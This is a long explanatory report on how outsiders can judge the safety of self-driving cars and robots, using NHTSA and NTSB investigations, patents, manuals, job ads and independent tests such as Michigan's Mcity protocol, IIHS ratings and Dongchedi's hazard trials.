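The suspected defect is in Tesla's degradation detection system. FSD relies on cameras, and this system should detect when glare, fog or dust impairs their view and warn the driver early enough to take over. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

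The closing report lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla reported two of the crashes after NHTSA had started asking questions. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) shows that none of the nine came from owners' complaints, whereas complaints made up three quarters of the reports in the traffic-law case. Drivers notice when a car runs a red light, but they may not realize that glare has blinded its cameras, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that this kind of fault is rare.

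According to the report, the fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the detection system. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also described gaps in its internal data that NHTSA thought could have led to under-reporting.

After 17 months, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released an update or which cars had it. An outsider shouldn't assume that the regulator has all the information it has the power to request.

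### Why the second letter reveals more

NHTSA wrote its first letter to Tesla in the visibility case, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), before it had seen any answers. It sent *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) on 2 July 2026, after reading Tesla's confidential answers. Several of the 24 requests in this later letter mention details that outsiders would otherwise have had little chance of finding.

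The best-known document is Tesla's internal "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and NHTSA thinks the document bears on how well Tesla understood the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects it directly to the decision to drop radar. The document's title doesn't show whether it is a test report, one engineer's argument or something else, so the safe conclusion is only that Tesla had a document about radar that NHTSA considers relevant to the crashes it is investigating.

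NHTSA also asked about a 2024 update that changed the color of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and it wants to see the studies behind the change. A quieter alert may be sensible if the old one went off so often that drivers ignored it, but it may also be easier to miss in the conditions where a driver needs it.

Other requests concern the balance between false alarms and missed hazards. A detection system that reacts to slight haze will slow the car unnecessarily, but one that requires stronger evidence will sometimes let the car keep driving when it can't see. NHTSA asked for counts of both kinds of error, and asked whether Tesla's efforts to reduce unnecessary braking had increased the number of real hazards that FSD missed. An independent tester could look for the same tradeoff by driving cars with different software versions toward a low sun under the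 same conditions.

In the letter, the regulator also quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is consistent with what FSD can do. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla must either defend that claim to the regulator or admit that Musk exaggerated.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. When NHTSA sent the letter, it had not sought a recall.

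### An audit, a petition and a recall

NHTSA sometimes investigates before a crash. It opened AQ26002, its audit of the Cybercab's certification, on the day the cars entered service, citing "public information." The opening summary has no table of failures because nobody had reported any. In it, NHTSA estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000, but Tesla had put only a small number into service, so the estimate isn't the size of the working fleet.

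The school-zone petition rests on much less evidence than its press coverage might suggest. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a request to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits near schools. The petitioner supplied three video links. NHTSA's summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), counts four incidents and no crashes, but the four incidents seem to be the petition itself and the three videos.

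NHTSA had only begun deciding whether to investigate when Claims Journal published *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), so "probe" is accurate only in a broad sense. By law, NHTSA has 120 days to grant or deny a petition, so a decision would be due by late January 2027. Anyone can read the petition under number 11766676 and judge the videos. A convincing video would show the car's speed, the posted limit and that the lower school-zone limit was in force. Even three convincing videos would show only that the cars sometimes speed, not how often.

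The recall that followed Pony.ai's 2021 crash shows what an investigation can uncover. Outsiders could see only that a test car had hit a divider and a sign, and might have blamed its cameras, steering or route planning.

The actual cause of the Pony.ai driving system's shutdown was a rounding error. Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, so two calculations that should agree can differ slightly. For example, many programming languages calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so a check that the sum equals exactly 0.3 fails. A similarly small difference apparently triggered the shutdown.

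The resulting recall covered three vehicles. Pony.ai had already corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted that as a sufficient remedy, according to the California State Assembly. Even a large number of test rides would probably not have exposed this fault, because it depended on a rare combination of errors. Investigators needed the company's cooperation and access to its code.

### What an open investigation does not measure

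NHTSA's defect investigation files are best used to learn how a system fails. They are a poor way to compare companies, because whether NHTSA opens a case depends as much on fleet size and visibility as on risk.

The traffic-law case opened with 44 complaints about 2.88 million Teslas, or one for every 65,000 cars. At the same rate, a startup's fleet of 500 would have less than a 1% chance of drawing a single complaint. Robotaxis drive much more than private cars, but even if that made complaints ten times as likely, the fleet would probably draw none. The startup's cars could be several times more dangerous than Tesla's and still attract no investigation. Pony.ai's three-car recall shows that NHTSA can act on a tiny fleet, but in that case it acted only after a crash.

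An open investigation doesn't mean a company is unusually dangerous. NHTSA has investigated even Waymo, over its cars' behavior around stopped school buses, and companies that report crashes thoroughly give investigators more to find.

Investigations are also slow. More than two and a half years passed between the fatal crash in November 2023 and NHTSA's letter of July 2026, and Tesla kept releasing new software throughout. By the time NHTSA reaches a conclusion, that conclusion may no longer apply to the software version on the road.

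Part of the delay comes from companies and part from NHTSA's limited capacity. The agency took 19 days to send its first letter in the visibility case in 2024, 57 days in the traffic-law case in 2025, and 106 days in the engineering analysis in 2026. The letters aren't equally complex, and a government shutdown took up much of the 57 days, so the trend doesn't prove that NHTSA had too few investigators. But each opening summary names only one investigator and one reviewer, and Tesla's answers can include thousands of pages, logs and videos. An agency with limited staff has to choose its cases, and it can reasonably choose those that affect millions of cars. Small developers are then less likely to face scrutiny, however risky their products are.

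### What the NTSB adds

In its defect investigations, NHTSA looks for a pattern across many vehicles, while the NTSB tries to explain a single accident. The NTSB publishes detailed facts from the vehicle's data that NHTSA often leaves out of its files.

*Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry within three days of the fatal Tesla crash in Katy, Texas. This was a special crash investigation, which studies a single crash and is separate from the defect process. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 of these involving Teslas since 2016. The NTSB investigated in parallel and within four weeks had disclosed that the driver overrode Full Self-Driving with the accelerator (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

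News coverage of such findings can blur important details. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* named Autopilot, a different Tesla system from FSD. The NTSB's own report is therefore worth checking for anyone counting crashes by product.

The NTSB also looks at what a company knew and when. Its BlueCruise investigation found that Ford had learned of one fatal crash from social media, which could not have been discovered by counting Ford's crash reports. But the NTSB investigates only a few of these crashes, generally serious ones, so its cases can explain how a system failed but not how often it fails.

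## What patents and other technical traces can show

A developer too small to attract a federal investigation may still apply for patents, and in each application it has to describe a problem and a solution. Patents are therefore good evidence of which hazards a company knew about and when. They are much weaker evidence of what it built, and almost no evidence of how well the product works.

### What a patent has to disclose

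A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time. In return, US law requires a description that would enable a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention without "undue experimentation". According to USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement*, part of the US patent office's manual for examiners, the inventor need not have built anything or designed a commercially viable version, and the description can leave out whatever specialists already know. The application may also contain "prophetic" examples, which describe results the inventor expects but has not obtained.

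Verb tense helps to separate real tests from predictions in a patent, because the US patent office's manual tells applicants not to write prophetic examples, which describe predicted results, in the past tense. "The car slowed in 18 of 20 trials" should therefore describe a real test, while "the car slows" may be only a prediction.

Inventors can patent an invention without knowing why it works, as Seymore (2019) explains in *Patenting the Unexplained*. A developer could patent a neural network that detects fog without being able to say why the network sometimes misses fog. Developers can usually keep training data, test results and failure rates secret too. Burk's *Patent Silences* reviews the "surprising number" of legal doctrines that let applicants leave things out.

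Companies often withhold the details that are most useful for judging safety. Tesla told California's Public Utilities Commission that its operational design domain (ODD) may contain trade secrets, such as how a car reacts when it leaves the ODD and how it then reaches a safe state. A company can patent its general approach to that problem without disclosing the settings it uses.

The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after its earliest filing date (OpenJurist, *35 USC 122*). USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* says a company can opt out if it certifies at filing that it has not sought, and will not seek, a patent on the invention in any other country that publishes applications at 18 months. The public then sees the application only if the office grants a patent.

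Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied in November 2021 to patent a way to queue cars' requests for help from remote operators. The patent, *Remote operation queueing for autonomous vehicles* (Mertens, 2024), was first published in December 2024. Anyone who searched Zoox's filings in 2023 would have missed it, and might have concluded that Zoox had not thought about several cars needing help at once.

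### How to search and read the filings

1. **Search by company and by inventor.** Some applications name only the inventors, and a company may file through a subsidiary.
2. **Record the earliest filing date.** It shows when the company knew of the problem, which may be years before the patent office granted the patent.
3. **Check the code after the patent number.** B2 means that the office published the application before granting the patent, and B1 means that it did not. A B1 patent may reflect a request for secrecy, or the office may simply have granted it within 18 months.
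4. **Group the filings by safety function**, using search terms like those in the table below.
5. **Read the stated problem before the claims.** The claims are numbered paragraphs that define what the owner can stop others from doing. The description usually explains the problem, and an assessor can treat it as an admission that the company knew of the hazard. It is not an admission that the company's product has the hazard, and lawyers may exaggerate a problem to make the invention look necessary.
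6. **Look for signs of use** in service manuals, on the machine itself, or on a web page where the company lists the patents that cover its products.

| Safety function | Search terms | What to find out elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | fail-safe, minimal risk, degraded | What does the machine do when it can't continue? |
| Sensing redundancy | redundant sensor, occlusion, lens cleaning | What happens when a sensor fails or gets dirty? |
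| Remote operation | teleoperation, remote guidance | How long does a stuck vehicle wait for help? |
| Human detection | proximity, pedestrian, protective stop | Which people might it fail to notice? |
| Force limits | contact force, torque limit | How hard can it push a person before it stops? |

### Tesla's cameras in fog

Tesla's patent on handling poor visibility is a good test of this procedure. *Fail-safe corrective actions based on vision information for autonomous vehicles* (Balakrishnan, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that divides a camera image into rectangles and scores how much visibility each has lost. The network can label the cause, such as haze, rain, smoke or fog. The car then adjusts its speed. The description also mentions braking or switching off automated driving so that a person can take over.

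Tesla first filed under that title on 20 May 2022, although the patent office did not grant the patent until May 2026. Tesla therefore knew that its cameras could lose visibility, and that the car needed a safe response, 18 months before the fatal November 2023 crash in NHTSA's visibility investigation.

This does not show that Tesla ignored the problem, because FSD already had a system for detecting degraded vision. NHTSA is investigating why that system failed to warn drivers in time. The patent doesn't show whether those cars lacked the patented method or had it and it worked badly. Its claims also don't specify a level of visibility at which the car must slow down.

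The patent filing suggests two things to check. The first is whether Tesla's cars display a message that names the condition, such as fog, and describes the car's response. One claim covers such a display, so a driver who saw one would have a sign that Tesla uses at least part of the invention. The second is what happens in the same conditions in a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel for a person to take over.

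Another Tesla patent shows how much a filing can differ from the hardware on the road. It covers a tiny wiper and fluid dispenser built around a camera lens, which run only when the image shows dirt, according to Electrek's *Tesla patents camera wiper for self-driving* (2026). TeslaMagz's *Tesla secures patent for human eye camera cleaning system* reports that Tesla filed it in May 2025. But Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were already using washer jets of a different design, and the Model Ys that Tesla sells to the public had neither system.

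Tesla has emphasized that its robotaxis are the same Model Ys that customers can buy, but it fits extra camera washers only to the robotaxis. This suggests that Tesla thinks a driverless car needs cleaner cameras than a supervised one. An assessor should therefore be careful about applying the robotaxis' safety record to customers' cars, especially in rain or snow.

### A robot that falls when it stops

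Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot for warehouses and factories. Its patent application *Escalating Hazard-Response of Dynamically Stable Mobile Robot in a Collaborative Environment* describes a problem with putting an emergency stop button on a two-legged robot. A four-wheeled warehouse robot usually stays where it is when it loses power, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so it collapses if someone disables it. It may fall on the person who pressed the button.

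In Agility's design, the robot slows down when it detects a risk to someone nearby. If the risk grows, it crouches or kneels to reduce how far it could fall, and it can then make a controlled stop. One claim covers reducing the extent of a fall by at least 50%, but that figure defines the claim's legal scope and is not a test result.

Agility has confirmed that the hazard affected a real product. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that by the third generation of Digit, the robot's only functional safety device was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if it had a problem communicating with the controller.

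None of this shows that Digit robots now in use crouch when people approach. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes Melonie Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, as saying there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", meaning robots that can safely share a space with people without handling the same objects.

Agility Robotics' *Virtual Patent Marking Notice* could provide better evidence of use because it links patents to versions of Digit. It lists two patents for version 4 but not for version 3, so reading them may show what Agility changed. But Agility warns that the list may be incomplete, and it last updated this copy in November 2024, too early to include any patent from the crouching application.

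A company's correspondence with the patent office can also be useful. Agility filed a second application under the same title in February 2025, and an examiner rejected its main claim as obvious, according to Prosecution Insights' page on that application. The examiner cited an older patent for a walking robot that squats after an emergency stop and a more recent application on detecting people nearby. The rejection was "final", but an applicant can still appeal or amend its claims.

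The rejection concerns whether the idea was new, so it isn't evidence that Digit is unsafe. It is more useful for judging Agility's rivals. Any company building a two-legged robot could have read in the older patent about squatting after a stop, so it has little excuse for having no plan for falls.

Agility had also argued that adding a check for people and obstacles to the older robot's emergency stop would delay the stop and might make it less safe. The examiner disagreed, because the older robot already took time to steady itself. Agility's own method includes a similar check, so a factory considering Digit should ask how long that check takes.

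### How far to trust patents

Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether people learn anything from patents. Roin (2005) was skeptical in *The Disclosure Function of the Patent System (or Lack Thereof)*. Ouellette surveyed nanotechnology researchers for *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012), and reported on IPWatchdog (2013) that 64% of the 211 respondents had read patents. This suggests that some specialists find patents worth reading, but an outsider trying to judge a car's safety has a harder task than a nanotechnology researcher looking for technical ideas.

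Chien complains in *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure* that the average patent is vague, full of legal language and hard to connect to commercial activity. The last problem is the most serious for a safety assessor, who needs to know about a particular product.

No study appears to have tested whether patents predict the safety of driverless cars or robots, or systematically compared those patents with the technology that companies deployed. Tesla's visibility patent is weak evidence for the method, because it is easy to find a relevant patent once NHTSA has opened an investigation. A fairer test would be to list every hazard in a company's filings up to some date, then count how many later led to a recall or investigation. The test should also count recalls for hazards not described in any filing, which would probably include Pony.ai's rounding error.

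Until somebody does this, patents are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for revising an estimate of risk. Patent counts are even less informative, because one company may file hundreds to deter lawsuits while another prefers trade secrets. A missing patent proves nothing about safety, since the company may have an unpublished application, buy the technology from a supplier, or use an idea too old to patent.

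### Job advertisements, manuals and other traces

Job advertisements can reveal a system before a company announces it. Popular Science reported in *Tesla seeks human ‘remote operators’ to help ‘autonomous’ robotaxi service* that Tesla had advertised for engineers to work on a "custom teleoperation system". Tesla later told Senator Markey that remote operators can take control of a robotaxi moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*. The advertisement showed only what Tesla intended to build and did not give those speed limits.

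Vacancies are also easy to overinterpret. The humanoid robot company Figure AI has advertised for a *Robotic Safety Engineer*. It might be expanding a strong safety team, replacing someone who left, or only starting to build a team. An advertisement may also stay online after the company has filled or dropped the post.

Companies sometimes disclose technical facts while lobbying. According to Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators*, Tesla told California's Public Utilities Commission in February 2026 that its service used both drivers in the cars and remote operators, and argued that this made it more reliable than Waymo. A company has reason to be accurate in a regulatory filing, but it also chooses the facts that help its case.

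Suppliers, by contrast, want to publicize who their customers are. NVIDIA announced that Agility was building NVIDIA's safety computer and software into Digit's system for detecting people. The announcement is decent evidence of which parts Agility chose, but not of how reliably the finished system will detect people.

The best evidence of a machine's hardware comes from service manuals and from teardowns, in which someone takes the machine apart. Tesla's *Glare Shield (Remove and Replace)* (2025) gives technicians instructions for removing a shield near the windshield cameras, so the part exists in cars that customers own. Tesla has also applied for a patent on a shield against sun glare, as Teslarati reported, but the manual doesn't show that the two designs are the same. A car may contain a part that its current software doesn't use, and a single teardown may not represent cars built a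 year later.

Documents for emergency services can be just as specific. A presentation that Zoox (2025) gave to Texas police lists the lidar (laser sensors), radar and cameras on its test cars. The list is better evidence of what those cars carry than any Zoox patent, but the cars have a safety operator, so it may not apply to Zoox's driverless vehicles.

Owner's manuals often list conditions in which a system may fail, which is useful when the company publishes no operational design domain (ODD). But lawyers add warnings to protect the company, so a long list doesn't mean the system is worse than a rival's.

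Release notes help show when software changed. Owners' dated screenshots of the notes might have helped NHTSA work out when Tesla released its visibility update, if the notes mentioned the change. But companies leave many changes out of these notes and may send an update to different cars weeks apart.

Securities filings are more reliable than most company publicity, because a company can face penalties for misleading investors. They may disclose investigations, recalls or large legal claims. But many private developers don't have to file them, and a large parent company can leave out a problem that is too small to affect its finances. Risk sections also tend to repeat the same general warnings every year, so it helps to compare the latest filing with the previous one. A new warning is more likely to reflect a specific problem.

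## Testing the vehicles from outside

A patent or a federal investigation may suggest that a car has trouble with glare or curbs. An outside test can check whether it does without relying on the developer's evidence. Outside tests are good at finding faults but poor at proving safety, because dangerous situations are rare and outsiders can seldom stage enough of them.

### Choosing a test

A tester has to choose where to test, what type of driving to test, how to get the vehicle, and whether to involve the company. Each choice limits what the tester can conclude from the results.

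| Choice | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Closed track | Whether the vehicle handles a hazard too dangerous to stage in traffic | Ordinary traffic, and features that work only on mapped public roads |
| Public road | How the vehicle behaves among real drivers | Hazards that may not come up in thousands of miles |
| Fixed scenarios | Whether the vehicle handles a particular hazard, and whether a rival does | Hazards the tester didn't think of |
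| Free driving | How often a person has to step in, and unexpected faults | Fair comparisons, unless every car drives the same route |
| Bought car | How the customer version behaves in conditions the tester controls | Driverless vehicles that are not for sale |
| Hailed ride | How the service drives on real trips | Whether a remote operator helped |
| With the company's help | What the software perceived, and crash rates from simulation | How the vehicle performs when the company hasn't prepared it |
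| Without help | How the vehicle performs when the company isn't expecting a test | Usually, why it failed |

If a company sells its cars but publishes no safety evidence, the best option is usually to buy one and run fixed scenarios on a track. With a robotaxi company, outsiders may only be able to hail rides, and passengers can't set up test scenarios such as a dummy child in the road.

Help from the company can make a test more accurate. Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars, encourages manufacturers to check that they are satisfied with how the laboratory has set up their cars (*Assisted Driving*, 2026). This prevents a wrong setting from spoiling the result, but the manufacturer then knows that a test is coming.

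Crash reports are a good guide to which hazards to test. *Assessment in Specific SAE Level 2-equipped Vehicle Crash-imminent Scenarios* (Kefauver, 2026) describes a project that uses the federal crash reports to choose scenarios for Level 2 cars. An assessor can do the same for one company, for example by starting with the poles and curbs that Tesla's robotaxis have hit.

### How many clean passes are enough

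If a car fails a scenario with probability *p* each time, its chance of passing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with *n* straight passes at 95% confidence. For 20 passes, that rate is 13.9%, slightly below the rule of three's estimate of 15%.

| Clean passes, no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
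|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A failure rate of 14% could make a car much more dangerous than a human driver. If the car met the hazard once every 10,000 miles, it would crash about once every 72,000 miles because of that hazard alone. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues had one police-reported crash every 246,000 miles from all causes.

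The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Twenty runs with the same dummy on one sunny afternoon provide little evidence of how the car would perform at dusk.

A failure is much more informative. If a car hits the dummy on its only attempt, the tester can rule out failure rates below 5% with the same confidence, and even 5% would be alarming for a car approaching a child. But this inference is valid only if the tester reports every attempt. One failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate as low as about one in 2,000, so someone who posts only the failure can make a rare fault look common.

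### Michigan's competency test

Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan, which has a test track called Mcity, have developed a more systematic approach. Their paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), proposes two tests for independent assessors to run. One resembles a human driving test, and the other estimates a crash rate.

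The first, the Behavioral Competency Test, covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in or to a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk. For each skill, the researchers vary the starting conditions, which in the cut-in test are the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds. They then work out how hard the automated car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compare that with human braking in recorded traffic. They drew on 11,701 recorded cut-ins.

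| Risk level | Braking needed to avoid a crash | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Little or none | No |
| Low | Common in human driving | Yes |
| Medium | As hard as in roughly the toughest 1% to 10% of recorded cases | Yes |
| High | As hard as in the toughest 1% | Yes, most densely |
| Infeasible | Harder than any human driver managed | No |

This avoids rigging the test, either by filling it with easy cases or by including crashes that no driver could have prevented. The car attempts each case three times and fails the whole skill if it collides in any run.

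Liu and colleagues used 36 cases to test the cut-in skill and aimed for 95% confidence. By the formula above, 36 independent passes would leave a failure rate of 8% plausible. The researchers infer more from each pass by assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. The easier the pass, the wider the range of similar cases they assume it covers.

This assumption is reasonable for a car whose behavior changes smoothly as the gap shrinks, but less safe for software that can fail under a narrow set of conditions. The researchers found such a fault in their second test, when the software they were evaluating got stuck in a small roundabout only if another car was in a particular position relative to it. A grid of test cases could easily miss a fault like that.

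### Making rare dangers common

The second test, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the software in simulated traffic and counts crashes over whole trips. The researchers adjusted the simulated human drivers until they crashed about as often as real drivers in Michigan (2.93 crashes per million miles in simulation, 3.00 in reality). At that rate, a good automated driver would cover hundreds of thousands of simulated miles between crashes. To produce crashes sooner, the simulation selects the nearby car best placed to cause one and makes it much more likely to drive dangerously.

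Counting these crashes directly would make the software look far too dangerous. The researchers correct for this with importance sampling, which gives each crash a weight based on how much more often the test produced that situation than normal traffic would:

estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all *n* trips, of (*P*/*q*) × (1 if the trip ended in a crash, 0 if not)

Here *P* is the probability of what the other cars did in normal traffic, and *q* is its probability in the test.

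Suppose another driver runs a red light in front of the automated car on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes half of the times this happens. Its true crash rate is one per 20,000 trips, so 1,000 ordinary trips would probably include no crashes. The researchers make the red-light runner appear on one trip in ten, which is 1,000 times as often. In 1,000 trips, the runner appears about 100 times and the car crashes about 50 times. To correct for the added red-light runners, the researchers count each crash as 1/1,000 of a crash. The total is then 0.05 crashes in 1,000 trips, or one per 20,000, which matches the true rate. Collecting 50 crashes in ordinary traffic would have taken about a million trips.

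Trips without a red-light runner need a correction too. They make up 90% of the test but 99.99% of normal driving, so each crash on one counts as 1.11 crashes. In the real test, the computer calculates this ratio at each moment of a trip and multiplies the results.

The estimate depends on the traffic model. If drivers ran that red light twice as often as the model assumed, the estimate would be half the true rate. The method also can't amplify a hazard that isn't in the simulation. Tesla's robotaxis have hit a metal chain and a trailer hitch, and a model built from the behavior of other drivers might not include either.

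### What the Michigan tests found

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, open-source software for Level 4 driving. The software passed six of the 14 skills. It handled traffic lights and cut-ins without a collision, though it usually overreacted to the cut-ins. But it hit pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk in 79% of runs and collided in 71% of runs when an oncoming car drifted into its lane.

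In the driving test, Autoware had about 3 crashes per 1,000 simulated miles after the correction, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers ran about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing time. They gave the software the exact positions of surrounding objects, so it didn't have to find them with sensors. A real car would also have crashes caused by failing to detect objects, which this rate excludes.

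These results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis because, as the researchers acknowledge, Autoware may not match systems like Waymo's. They are better evidence that the method finds faults. Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout problem after the researchers reported it. The tests also showed that the software sometimes stopped at a green light for a car facing a red one, because its predictions ignored traffic signals.

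The researchers also tried the competency test on a real Tesla Model 3 running FSD version 12.5.5, an older release. They used a dummy car and a dummy child mounted on low robotic platforms that a car can safely drive over. The test covered two skills, responding to a car turning left across the Tesla's path and to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, with five cases for each, and the Tesla passed all ten.

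The Tesla's result is encouraging because Autoware failed both skills in simulation. But Autoware faced 99 cases for the left-turning car and 33 for the pedestrian, with three runs of each. By the simple formula, the Tesla's five passes per skill leave a failure rate of 45% plausible. The researchers presented the Tesla test to show that the method works on a real car, and it would be wrong to cite it as a safety rating.

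The researchers tested the Tesla without the company's help, attaching only a precise GPS receiver, so they could do the same with any car they can buy. The driving test, however, requires thousands of laps in mostly simulated traffic, so the tester has to run the company's software on a computer or send data about virtual cars to a real vehicle. For a physical trial with Autoware, the researchers used their own modified Lincoln and sent it the positions of virtual cars.

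Liu and colleagues call both tests "black-box" because the tester doesn't need to know how the software works. But the tester still needs a way to run the software, and a developer that publishes nothing can refuse to provide one. So only the competency test can be done without the company's consent, and it doesn't produce a crash rate as the driving test does.

### Testing whether the car keeps its driver attentive

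The safety of a Level 2 system depends on the person supervising it, so IIHS tests whether the car notices when that person stops paying attention, rather than how well it drives. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated only one of 14 systems, Lexus Teammate, acceptable. It rated two marginal and 11 poor, including both of Tesla's, Autopilot and FSD.

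The method is cheap and easy to copy. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) describes covering the camera that watches the driver, draping cheesecloth over the driver's face, and strapping an ankle weight to the steering wheel to imitate a hand. The driver also looks down while holding a foam block the size of a phone. In this test, Lexus Teammate sounded an alert after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16.

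IIHS runs most tests three times and counts the worst result. If a fault occurs in one run out of five, three runs would still miss it about half the time. For systems that work only on mapped highways, IIHS needs the manufacturer to verify some results, including how the system responds to an unbelted driver. If the manufacturer refused to cooperate, the test could have gaps even though anyone can buy the car.

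The ratings are now old. IIHS tested Tesla software version 2023.7.10, which predates a December 2023 recall, and its table still listed the same 14 systems in January 2026. IIHS does not appear to have published a newer round. The ratings still show which safeguards were possible in 2024, because in each category at least one system performed well.

IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) reports that the Tesla Model Y earned the institute's top award in September 2026. The criteria cover crash protection, headlights and automatic braking, so the award does not measure whether FSD keeps its driver attentive.

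Euro NCAP also considers what the manufacturer tells drivers, which an outsider can check without driving the car. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025), which covers nine cars, accuses Tesla of misleading consumers through the name and marketing of Autopilot.

### Dongchedi's hazard tests

The largest public test of how these systems handle hazards comes from China. In July 2025 Dongchedi, a car website backed by ByteDance, closed a highway and drove 36 models through up to six dangerous situations each, such as a car ahead swerving to reveal a stopped vehicle or a dummy boar crossing the road. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports 183 highway runs. *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations* (Davidson, 2025) describes a second round on city streets,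 in which 26 cars each faced nine situations.

Testing on a real highway was sensible, because some manufacturers restrict their systems to public roads and a track might not have shown them at their best. Even so, *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that the average pass rate was only about 36% and that 15 models failed every highway situation they faced. Only 58% of the cars stopped safely when a dummy child ran into the road.

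Tesla did best, with its Model X passing 13 of 15 situations and its Model 3 passing 10. Elon Musk promoted the result, and TechNode (2025) quoted a post that emphasized Tesla's lack of local training data.

Each car had only one attempt at each situation, so the ranking is much less reliable than the overall results. On the highway, the two Teslas failed different situations, although they apparently had the same system. The M7, from the Chinese brand Aito, passed two of five situations, and the brand's more expensive M8 passed one of six. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) suggested that some systems might have performed unusually well or badly that day. It also noted that Dongchedi entered only each brand's best performer in some of the harder situations, so the cars didn't all face the same situations.

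Critics said that Dongchedi had not controlled enough variables, and alleged that people had interfered with some runs or that something had blocked a car's sensors. Dongchedi replied that it had tested every car under the same conditions and that the results applied only to the situations tested. Huawei's car alliance, whose models did less well than its marketing might lead people to expect, acknowledged the test but declined to comment on it. The state broadcaster CCTV at first presented the test as a joint project, then removed its own name from the post.

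Video of the pedals and a data log from every run would have settled most of the argument about interference. Without them, an assessor should be cautious about drawing conclusions from any one car's failure. But interference in a few runs could hardly explain why so many cars from over 20 brands failed.

Dongchedi does not appear to have run another round in 2026. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the Chinese government has since approved a mandatory safety standard for these systems. Walla's *הסינים וטסלה בתחתית* (2026) reports that the British magazine Auto Express tested driver aids in seven popular models, ranked two Chinese cars last and also marked Tesla down. Tesla can come first in one test and near the bottom in another because the tests use different tasks and the cars may have different software.

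### Long drives that count interventions

The simplest outside test is to drive a car a long distance and count how often a person has to take over. In September 2024 AMCI Testing, a US firm that evaluates cars, reported on more than 1,000 miles of driving with FSD versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3 in Southern California. Its drivers intervened more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles.

Unlike crashes, interventions are common enough to measure in 1,000 miles. Allowing only for chance, 75 interventions imply a true rate of about one every 11 to 17 miles. Most probably did not prevent a crash, but without a driver, the car would match the human rate of one police-reported crash every 246,000 miles only if no more than about one in 19,000 did. This intervention rate is strong evidence that those versions were not ready to drive unsupervised, but weak evidence about FSD today, because Tesla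 has replaced the software many times since.

An intervention count has some of the same problems as California's disengagement reports, since a nervous driver takes over sooner than a relaxed one. An outside tester can remove much of this bias by using the same drivers and route for several cars, and by asking other people to judge the video without knowing which car it shows. Volunteers who log their own drives on sites such as the FSD Community Tracker cover many more miles, but they choose their own routes and are often enthusiasts.

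Official testers are also beginning to score drives on public roads. *Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance* (2026), from ASEAN NCAP, which rates new cars in Southeast Asia, includes scoring for these drives. Shared rules about what counts as a mistake would make results from different testers easier to compare.

### Updates, maps and staged tests

A software update can make a test result obsolete. Repeating the whole test after each update is usually too expensive, but a tester can repeat the scenarios the car failed. If the old version failed a scenario one time in four, 11 passes in a row are good evidence that the new version does better. If it failed one time in 20, the tester needs 59 in a row. Testers should report the software version, the hardware and the date with every result.

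Location also matters. A robotaxi that drives well in its mapped part of Austin may do worse in a new city. If a vehicle has no trouble at a well-known problem spot, such as the intersection in Joppa, Maryland, the developer may have fixed the problem only there, so it would be better to test similar intersections that haven't been in the news.

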